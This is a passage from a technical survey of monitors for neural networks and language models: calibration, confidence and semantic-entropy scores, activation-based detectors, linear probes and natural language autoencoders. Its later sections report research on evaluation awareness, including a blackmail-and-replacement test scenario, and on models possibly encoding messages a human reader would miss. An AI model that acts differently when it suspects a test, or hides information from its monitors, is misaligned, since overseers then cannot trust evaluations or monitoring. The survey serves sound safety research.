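*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. Some of the most accurate, notably vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated. Larger models within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated on familiar images, but neither size nor training data could explain the differences between families. One convolutional network had an expected calibration error of about 0.018 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues concluded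 that architecture is probably a major factor in calibration.

Galil and colleagues tested 523 classifiers and found almost no overall correlation between size and calibration error. Within a single model family the correlation was often strong, but its direction varied between families. In the XCiT family, larger models were better calibrated, but their confidence was worse at ranking correct predictions above errors. The DLA family showed the opposite pattern. An operator who moves to a larger model therefore can't tell from size alone whether calibration or ranking will improve.

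In contrast to the 2017 finding, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that the more recent models ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT are systematically underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. A top-probability threshold set for the older model would tend to raise too many alarms on the newer one.

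Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence with little computation. The engineer divides all the logits by one number, chosen on held-out data, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the vision transformer's to 0.021. Galil and colleagues found that it usually improved the ranking of errors too.

Temperature scaling can worsen calibration on unfamiliar data, which is where an OOD monitor matters most. When Hekler and colleagues severely corrupted the test images, temperature scaling raised EVA's calibration error by 0.034. They also found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers on four kinds of medical image. The pattern is different on everyday photographs, so an operator can't assume that a model's calibration on one task will carry over to another.

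### Four ways to measure a language model's confidence

A language model gives a probability to every token, but an operator wants to know how far to trust a whole answer. Researchers have four main ways of estimating this from the token probabilities.

One measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its reply, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long replies have tiny products, so researchers usually take an average per token, as in perplexity. Unlike a perplexity filter, this measure uses the monitored model's probabilities for its own reply. Another measure averages the entropy of the next-token distributions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

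The probability a model assigns to its output depends on the wording as well as the answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability of one answer among them. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a false statement can also be very predictable if it follows a common pattern. Some services don't return token probabilities. An operator can compute them with an open model instead, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this measures the open model's uncertainty about the text rather than the original model's.

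The operator shows the model its answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "true", which researchers call P(True).

The operator can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". This works with any chat model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns that the result is sensitive to how the prompt is phrased. The result also reflects both the model's uncertainty and how accurately the model puts it into words.

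An operator can measure agreement between sampled answers by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checking whether the answers mean the same thing. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to catch confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

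A second language model does the comparing. It puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, the share of the K answers in group k is p_k, and the score is

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

If seven of ten answers name Paris, two name Lyon and one names Marseille, their entropy H is 0.80 nats. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

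The four methods need different access to the model:

| Method | What the model's provider must supply | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities for the reply's tokens | Almost none |
| P(True) | The probability of one token | One short query |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One short query, or an added instruction |
| Semantic entropy, by counting | Text only | Several full answers, plus comparisons |
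| Semantic entropy, weighted by likelihood | Text and token probabilities | The same |

The weighted version comes from *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark whose implementation adds up the likelihoods of the answers in each group.

### Tests on several model families

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for clinics and calls it model-agnostic because it needs no retraining and works across different models. The procedure runs on any model that can answer a question twice, but the evidence suggests that its scores often don't mean the same thing on each model.

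In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 experiments on models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and took the share of the most common one as the model's confidence. Base models, which have had only their initial training on text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters.

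Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a base model gives its most likely answer a 70% probability on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its training loss by shifting some probability away from those answers, and long training should produce such easy improvements. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before writing the first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer.

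That condition fails when a model has to reason its way to an answer, and calibration failed there too. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. Later training to follow instructions also worsened calibration, mostly by making models overconfident. In one Mistral lineage, a version trained to imitate example replies stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on preferences between replies did not. Chat products use models with this kind of later training, and many of those models now reason before they answer.

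The other three methods suffer as well. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. These are the calibration errors, with the last four columns for the tuned models in their normal chat format:

| Model | Answer probabilities, base | Answer probabilities, tuned | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
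|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Tuning made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. The loss of calibration varied greatly between models, and so did the ranking of the methods. Of the three methods that question the model, P(True) was the best on five of the six models, but the verbal scale beat it on Gemma 3 4B. The percentage beat the verbal scale only on Llama 3.1 70B. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models, but it was consistently worse on these newer models.

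The test is harsher than ordinary use because the models had to rate all four options, only one of which was right. A model that always gave 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.65 here, but 0.20 if it rated only its own answers and 70% of them were right. The table measures calibration rather than ranking, so it is better evidence of whether a threshold will transfer than of how many errors each method can catch.

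Some of the overconfidence came from the chat format. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the answer as the user's suggestion, the models assigned it lower confidence than when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True) and 27 with the verbal scale. An operator can improve calibration without retraining by presenting answers as the user's.

Developers can do more to improve calibration during training. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning made open models overconfident regardless of the dataset, and that a small change to the training targets reduced the problem. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding a model in training when its correct answers agree with each other and its incorrect ones don't. Because both remedies are applied in training,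 the quality of a confidence monitor depends partly on choices the operator never sees. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

How well confidence measures work also depends on the type of question. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 of them on five language models and found that they performed worse when the uncertainty came from anything besides gaps in the model's knowledge. Questions with many acceptable answers made the models look too uncertain. For instance, a model asked repeatedly to name a French river might answer Seine, Loire and Rhône, which gives high semantic entropy even though every answer is correct. Ambiguous questions made the models look too certain.

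### Moving the monitor to a new model

An operator who changes models can keep the monitor's code but must reset its threshold. Restoring the false-positive rate takes only a few thousand ordinary, unlabelled inputs.

Recall is harder to restore, because the operator needs cases that the new model is known to get wrong in order to estimate it. The same kind of cases are needed to find out whether P(True) still beats the verbal scale. Old examples may not work, because the new model may get them right.

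### Confident errors

A confidence threshold can't separate an error from correct answers with the same score, and some models make many such errors. Galil and colleagues compared EfficientNet-V2-XL with a less accurate vision transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM. Rejecting the least confident half of the transformer's predictions could bring its accuracy on the rest to 95%. No amount of rejection could bring EfficientNet to 95%, because too many of its mistakes were among its most confident answers.

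Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical result showing that networks which replace negative values with zero, as most image classifiers of the time did, can give arbitrarily high softmax confidence to inputs far from their training data. If an engineer keeps multiplying an image's pixel values by larger numbers, the gaps between such a network's logits eventually grow in proportion, and the top probability approaches 100%.

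When a language model is confidently wrong, it has typically picked up a false belief in training. If it gives the same wrong date in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0, the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect confabulations, which vary from sample to sample. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with the token probabilities of all the sampled answers, but still finds consistently confident hallucinations difficult to identify. A confidence monitor can also miss a harmful reply, since a model may be quite sure of the next step in a dangerous recipe. To catch such cases, a monitor needs information beyond the confidence score, perhaps from another model or from the activations.

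## The case for reading the model's internal activations

A classifier's output preserves only a small part of what the network has computed. In *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), for example, the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network turns 512 activations into 10 logits, so the activations can vary in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. A monitor that reads the activations could distinguish two inputs that differ greatly along those directions, even if they have the same top probability and energy score and no confidence monitor could tell them apart.

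Reading a model's internal activations gives white-box monitors a chance of catching confident errors. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) points out that training does not teach a network to lower its confidence on inputs from unknown classes. The paper assumes that inputs of the same class produce similar activations in the later layers. If so, an elephant on a billboard might get a high probability for "stop" and still produce activations unlike those of any stop sign.

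A model's activations depend on its weights as well as its input, so they show how that model represents a photograph, though they add no information about the photograph itself. For example, heavy rain might change one network's activations for a sign much more than another's.

The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the monitor's processing of them. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop, even when it monitored several layers.

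### Distance to the class means

One way to use activations is to measure how far they lie from those of familiar inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start with a finished classifier and run its N training images through it again. For each image x_i they record f(x_i), the vector of activations just before the logits. They then compute a mean vector μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix V that all the classes share:

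μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i in class c} f(x_i)

V = (1/N) Σ_i (f(x_i) − μ_{y_i})(f(x_i) − μ_{y_i})ᵀ

N_c is the number of training images in class c, and y_i is the class of image i. The monitor's score for a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

score(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more if familiar inputs vary little in that direction. Suppose a class has its mean at (5, 5), and its two activations vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. An input at (7, 5) is 2 units from the mean, which is 2 standard deviations, so its score is 2² = 4. An input at (5, 6) is only 1 unit away, but that is 5 standard deviations, so its score is 5² = 25.

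Lee and colleagues justify the method by assuming that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Under that assumption, the probability of each class given the activations has the form of a softmax classifier. Other distributions can lead to the same softmax probabilities, so a softmax classifier doesn't imply that the activations are Gaussian. As a check, the researchers assigned test images to the nearest class mean, and this was about as accurate as the network's own softmax layer.

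One test used a CIFAR-10 network, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, and allowed false alarms on 5% of familiar images. A monitor using the network's top probability detected 32% of the house numbers, and one using the Mahalanobis distance detected 55%. Two additions raised the second figure to 96%. One combines the distances from several layers, with weights from a logistic regression trained on validation examples. The other adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, which helps to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Finding that direction requires computing gradients back through the network, so this version takes considerably more computation than reading activations the model has already computed.

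The method also needs enough data to estimate the covariance matrix V, which has 131,328 distinct entries for a vector of 512 activations and about 8.4 million for a vector of 4,096. Sun and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance on one network using ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They attribute this to the difficulty of modelling so many classes as Gaussians.

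### Clipping large activations

Sun and colleagues found that unfamiliar images often produce a few unusually large activations in the layer before the logits. These can push up a logit and make the network look confident. Their method, ReAct, caps each activation h_i at a limit c:

h̄_i = min(h_i, c)

The last layer then computes logits from the capped activations, and the monitor calculates an output score from those logits, usually the energy score. ReAct is therefore a way to repair a confidence monitor, but it needs access to the activations.

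Suppose a class's logit is the sum of three activations. A familiar image with activations (0.8, 0.9, 0.7) gets a logit of 2.4, and an unfamiliar one with (0.1, 6, 0.2) gets 6.3. Capping each activation at c = 1 leaves the familiar image's logit at 2.4 but lowers the unfamiliar image's to 1.3, so it now looks like the less familiar of the two.

To set the clipping threshold c, the engineer records activations on familiar images and takes a high percentile. Sun and colleagues got the best results with the 90th percentile, which was 1.00 on their main ImageNet network. At a false-positive rate of 5%, clipping raised the energy score's average recall on four collections of unfamiliar images from 42% to 69%. It also lowered the network's accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but an operator can avoid this loss by using the unclipped activations for the prediction.

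A limit that is too low does more harm than good. At the 65th percentile, where c was 0.50, recall fell to 25%. Copying c from one network to another is therefore risky. If an engineer doubled all the activations in the layer and halved the weights that follow, the network's outputs would stay the same, but a limit of 1.00 would now have the effect that 0.50 had before, and recall would fall from 69% to 25%.

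Sun and colleagues also derived why clipping affects unfamiliar images more. They model an activation on familiar images as a Gaussian variable with its negative values replaced by zero. Networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, make this replacement. If the Gaussian has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average amount that clipping removes is

E[h − h̄] = σ φ(a) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(a)), with a = (c − μ)/σ

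where φ and Φ are the standard Gaussian density and cumulative distribution. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, clipping removes 0.04 on average if σ is 0.5, and 0.20 if σ is 1. Activations on unfamiliar images vary more and have a longer tail of high values, so clipping removes more from them.

The large activations may come partly from batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations using averages and variances from the training data. When Sun and colleagues recomputed those statistics on a batch of unfamiliar images, the abnormal pattern disappeared. But they saw similar patterns in networks with other kinds of normalisation, so batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

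### Boxes

The box monitor by Henzinger and colleagues doesn't fit a distribution at all. For each class, the engineer collects the activations of correctly classified training images at a chosen layer and records the lowest and highest value of each neuron. These limits, l_i and u_i, define a box. At runtime the monitor looks up the box for the class that the network has predicted, and accepts the prediction only if

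l_i ≤ h_i ≤ u_i for every neuron i

Suppose the layer has two neurons and the training activations for a class are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (1.5, 3). The first neuron ranges from 1 to 2 and the second from 2 to 4, so the box is [1, 2] by [2, 4]. A new input with activations (1.8, 5) is outside the box because 5 is greater than 4, so the monitor raises an alarm.

An input at (1, 4) would pass because each value is within its own range, even though it breaks the pattern in all three training examples, where the second value is twice the first. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing a class's activations into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each one. The monitor accepts an input that falls inside any of the boxes for its predicted class.

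An engineer can make the test more or less strict by shrinking or enlarging the boxes. The box in the example would have to double in size around its centre at (1.5, 3) to include (1.8, 5). Henzinger and colleagues compute this enlargement factor for inputs that fall outside the boxes and use it to choose an enlargement that gives an acceptable number of false alarms.

A box monitor never flags an example used to build it. This guarantee is useful, but it means a single odd training image can stretch a box and let through many unfamiliar inputs. *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues) avoids this by giving each neuron a range of about two standard deviations either side of its class mean. The monitor raises an alarm if too few neurons are within their ranges. Its detection rate was similar to or better than the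 box monitor's in most tests, although it ignores the relationships between neurons. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines these ranges with the clusters from the box monitor. This improved detection on CIFAR-10 but made little difference on traffic signs.

### Stored on-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, keep even less information about each neuron. They record only whether it is on or off:

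p_i = 1 if h_i > 0, and 0 otherwise

For each class, the monitor stores every pattern that correctly classified training images produce. At runtime, it counts the neurons that differ between the new pattern and each pattern stored for the predicted class. This count is called the Hamming distance. The monitor raises an alarm if the distance to every stored pattern is greater than γ. For example, if the stored patterns are 1011 and 1010, a new pattern of 0010 is one neuron away from the closer of them, so the monitor accepts it only if γ is at least 1.

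On handwritten digits, where the network misclassified 1.19% of validation images, Cheng and colleagues report what happened as they increased γ:

| Allowed difference γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network had misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |

Raising γ from 0 to 2 makes the alarms more reliable, but the monitor misses more errors. Out of 10,000 images, the network would misclassify 119. With γ at 0, the monitor would flag 766 images, including about 82 of the errors. With γ at 2, it would flag only 60, including about 19 of the errors. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 11% to 32%, while the share of errors caught falls from 69% to 16%.

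Storing the patterns can also take a lot of memory. Cheng and colleagues use a compact data structure called a binary decision diagram, which they say has a practical limit of around 200 neurons. For traffic signs, they monitored only a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer, the ones with the most influence on the output. When Henzinger and colleagues tried the method on all 84, their computer, which had 8 gigabytes of memory, ran out.

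### Linear probes on language models

A chat model has no fixed list of classes like "stop" and "yield", so engineers usually train a probe for each thing they want to detect. For a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, they would collect harmful and harmless conversations, run them through the model and save the activation vector h_t for every token t at one layer. In the simplest design, they average these vectors over the T tokens of each conversation:

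h̄ = (1/T) Σ_t h_t

The probe multiplies the average by a weight vector w, adds a constant b and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h̄ + b)))

Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise

L = −Σ_j [y_j log p_j + (1 − y_j) log(1 − p_j)] + λ‖w‖²

where y_j is 1 if conversation j is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The last term discourages large weights. Running the probe is extremely cheap. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, the probe does 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion.

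Averaging the activations and then scoring the result is equivalent to scoring each token and then averaging the scores, because w·h̄ is the average of the w·h_t. Either way, a brief signal can disappear in a long conversation. If one token scores 10 before the final conversion and the other 999 score 0, the average is 0.01. Production probes therefore often combine tokens in other ways.

A simpler way to get a weight vector is to subtract the average activations of the harmless conversations from those of the harmful ones:

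w = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

This difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation, but it gives too much weight to noisy activations. Suppose the two averages differ by 2 in the first activation and by 1 in the second. Within each group, the activations are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. The second activation separates the groups much better, despite its smaller difference. The probe uses weights of 2 and 1, and its AUROC is 0.67.

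If the groups are Gaussian and share a covariance matrix V, the best weights are

w = V⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

In the example, the weights are 0.125 and 4, which give an AUROC of 0.93. With enough data, logistic regression approaches these weights, for the same reason that Lee and colleagues could connect Gaussian classes with a softmax classifier.

The simpler probe can be safer when there is little data. With 200 conversations and 4,096 activations, logistic regression can almost always find weights that separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A strong penalty λ and a test on new conversations are therefore essential. Both kinds of probe can also pick up a coincidence in the data. If all the harmful examples are about computers and all the harmless ones are about cooking, the probe may detect computers rather than harm.

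### What ties each method to a model

All five methods need a new fitted monitor for each model, but for an engineer who changes models, refitting may be a minor job. A more serious problem arises if the new model breaks an assumption on which the recipe depends:

| Method | What the recipe assumes about the network | What the engineer refits for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations of each class form a roughly Gaussian cluster | Class means, covariance, layer weights, threshold |
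| ReAct | Unfamiliar inputs cause unusually large positive activations just before the logits | Limit c, threshold |
| Boxes | Inputs of the same class have similar activations at the chosen layer | Clusters, ranges, enlargement |
| On-off patterns | The monitored neurons use ReLU | Stored patterns, choice of neurons, γ |
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of activations at some layer separates the groups | Weights, constant, layer, threshold |

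Of these, the on-off patterns depend most explicitly on the activation function. The monitored neurons have to use ReLU, which makes a neuron's output zero when it is off, though the rest of the network can use other functions. Many transformers use smoother functions that let small negative values through. An engineer could record whether each value is positive, but a neuron counted as off would still affect the next layer.

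Henzinger and colleagues make no assumption about the activation function, and they say their method applies to different architectures. They add that it needs access to the layers, so it isn't a black-box method. ReAct's derivation assumes ReLU, but its formula can be applied to any activations. A later section looks at the evidence on whether these methods stay accurate on other image architectures.

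The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. On handwritten digits, Hashemi and colleagues detected 45% of unfamiliar inputs by monitoring the fifth layer of an eight-layer network and 74% by monitoring the eighth, with a similar rate of false alarms. Their later study got better results from the values just before the activation function than from those just after. A new model may have a different number of layers, so an engineer can't assume that the old choice is still the best.

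A probe trained on one model can't score another model's activation vectors if they have a different length. Even if the lengths match, the engineer usually has to retrain the probe.

Labels can sometimes be reused for a new model. A request for malware gets the same label whichever model receives it, so an engineer can run the same conversations through the new model and retrain the probe. But if the label records whether the model answered correctly, someone has to check the new model's answers. The image monitors also depend on the model this way, because the box and pattern methods use only training images that the network classifies correctly.

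Refitting can be quick. Henzinger and colleagues needed roughly three minutes per dataset on a laptop to cluster the activations and build the boxes for the handwritten digits, the pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The engineer then has to use examples left out of the fitting to choose a threshold or how much to enlarge the boxes, and test the monitor again.

### Turning activations into text

Engineers can train a probe only for something they have thought of and have examples of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into English without this restriction. The researchers developed it at Anthropic to study models before release.

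A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description and predicts the original vector. Training reduces the average squared error

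L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation vector, z is the verbalizer's description and R(z) is the reconstructor's prediction. The reconstructor gets only the description, so an accurate prediction means that the words carry information about the activations.

When the researchers started with unmodified copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained it to produce summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation, and trained the reconstructor to work backwards from the same summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

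FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − m‖²

Here m is the average activation vector. An FVE of 0 means the predictions are no better than always predicting m, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. FVE typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 in the first stage of training, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to look for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and learns a secret it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, the model did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

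The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had a language model grade the descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. In the destructive-coding test, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

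Nobody can directly observe whether the model represents a situation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurement changed as expected between tests and real use. The method's flag rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

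The researchers also changed the activations directly. They computed the difference between the model's activations for a prompt stating that the model was in a test and for a matching control prompt. Adding this difference to the activations raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed the same every time, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

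Counting a transcript as aware if the grader flags any one of its 50 descriptions could easily inflate the results. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 200, and these errors were independent, about 22% of transcripts would count as aware by chance. This probably doesn't explain the results, because the rate on real conversations is very low. A harder problem is that a description can mention an exam-like format without the model treating the conversation as a test. The researchers say this distinction made the grader difficult to design. They graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. The rewritten prompts don't fully resolve the problem, because they are both more realistic and less like exams.

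*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of the method, accepts that the three checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. That is enough to support the case for white-box monitors, since the model's text often showed no sign of that state. But it doesn't establish that the English description accurately describes the model's reasoning. The percentages also aren't calibrated. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

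### Whether a better text monitor would do

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of people writing in English. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The activations therefore held information that the model could not reliably report when asked, though that information may still be available from the text.

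Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. For this kind of information, an operator could use a more capable text monitor instead of reading the activations, though that monitor would cost more to run than a probe. The case for reading activations is stronger for facts about the model that its text doesn't reveal, such as whether it recognises a test.

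Even there, reading activations has limits. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLA descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The descriptions got better at this early in training but then stopped improving, and changes to the method didn't help. The researchers suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

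### False descriptions and high costs

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an independent test on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, in which one NLA was deliberately started from false descriptions of the text. After training, its FVE was 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an NLA that started normally, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In the normal NLA, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% before reinforcement learning to 7.6% by the end. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is true.

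The larger NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did better. The text supported 64% of its statements about general themes but only 24% of those about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirming them with other methods. Bazzani and Mossing improved accuracy by adding a short final training stage that rewards true statements and penalises false ones.

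Two models trained together could also develop a private code, with wording that carries information a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead checks by replacing the reconstructor with one trained independently.

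For now, an NLA takes too much compute to use as a runtime monitor on every token. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector, so a conversation of 19,000 tokens would need about 9.5 million tokens of description. Averaging activations over many tokens reduces the compute needed, but Bazzani and Mossing found that this hides information that appears at only a few positions. When a model had invented a fact, averaging within the invented passage made the invention easier to detect, but averaging over a longer stretch made it harder. It is more practical to use an NLA to discover a problem in a sample of conversations, then train a probe that takes little compute to watch for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that linear probes might also detect evaluation awareness while being less able to invent things.

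An NLA is also closely tied to its model, since both of its parts are built from copies of that model. The reinforcement learning stage for Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Developers may not have to repeat this stage for every update. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same model, although they did not study this carefully. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) worked with models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's.

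## Whether the thing to detect belongs to the input or to the model

A request for help making a nerve agent is harmful whichever model receives it, but when one model makes a mistake, another may not make the same mistake on the same input. An operator who changes models can therefore reuse labels for harmful requests more easily than labels for errors. At first, then, the case for a monitor that works on any model seems strongest for harmful requests and weakest for errors.

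Some detection targets depend on both the input and the model. For example, an operator may care only about harmful requests that the model would answer.

### Two definitions of a bad input

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, put the distinction into symbols. Let Ω(x) be the right answer for an input x, and f(x) the network's answer. The scope of the network is the set of inputs that it gets right:

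D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect error monitor raises an alarm (1) exactly when an input is outside that scope:

m_f*(x) = 0 if x is in D_f, and 1 otherwise

Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection. In OOD detection, the set D_ID of inputs from the same distribution as the training data takes the place of the scope:

m*(x) = 0 if x is in D_ID, and 1 otherwise

Only the first definition includes the network f. If an engineer replaces f with a network that has a different architecture or different weights, the scope will probably change, and the ideal error monitor will change with it. The ideal OOD monitor stays the same as long as the task and the training data do.

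Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection. Researchers use it because they expect a network to do well on inputs that resemble its training data and badly on everything else. But a network can be right about an unfamiliar image, as with the traffic sign in the rain, and an OOD monitor may then reject a good prediction. The network can also get a familiar image wrong, and even a perfect OOD monitor would miss that error.

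The boundary of D_ID is also hard to draw. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test photographs to three levels. The network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% of the photographs at successively brighter levels. Anyone building an OOD test has to decide at which level the photographs become OOD. If they choose the first brighter level, a perfect OOD monitor rejects about four correct predictions for every error it stops. They could instead call a set of images OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a fixed threshold. This rule is unambiguous, but it applies to sets rather than single images, and its result depends on the network.

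Unfamiliar classes are the simplest case, and the two definitions agree on them. Any network that can answer only with traffic signs is wrong about the elephant, whatever its weights, because "elephant" is not one of its possible answers.

### What a perfect OOD detector misses

To see how much the difference matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues built 27 OOD datasets by pairing each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine unfamiliar ones. Of the nine, three contained new classes, three altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make a network fail. They ran each dataset through two convolutional architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, which gave 54 scenarios.

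They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known labels to flag every unfamiliar input and no familiar ones. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, its median recall for the network's errors was below 0.93, so in most of them it missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was even lower for altered and adversarial images, and many of the images flagged there were ones the network had classified correctly.

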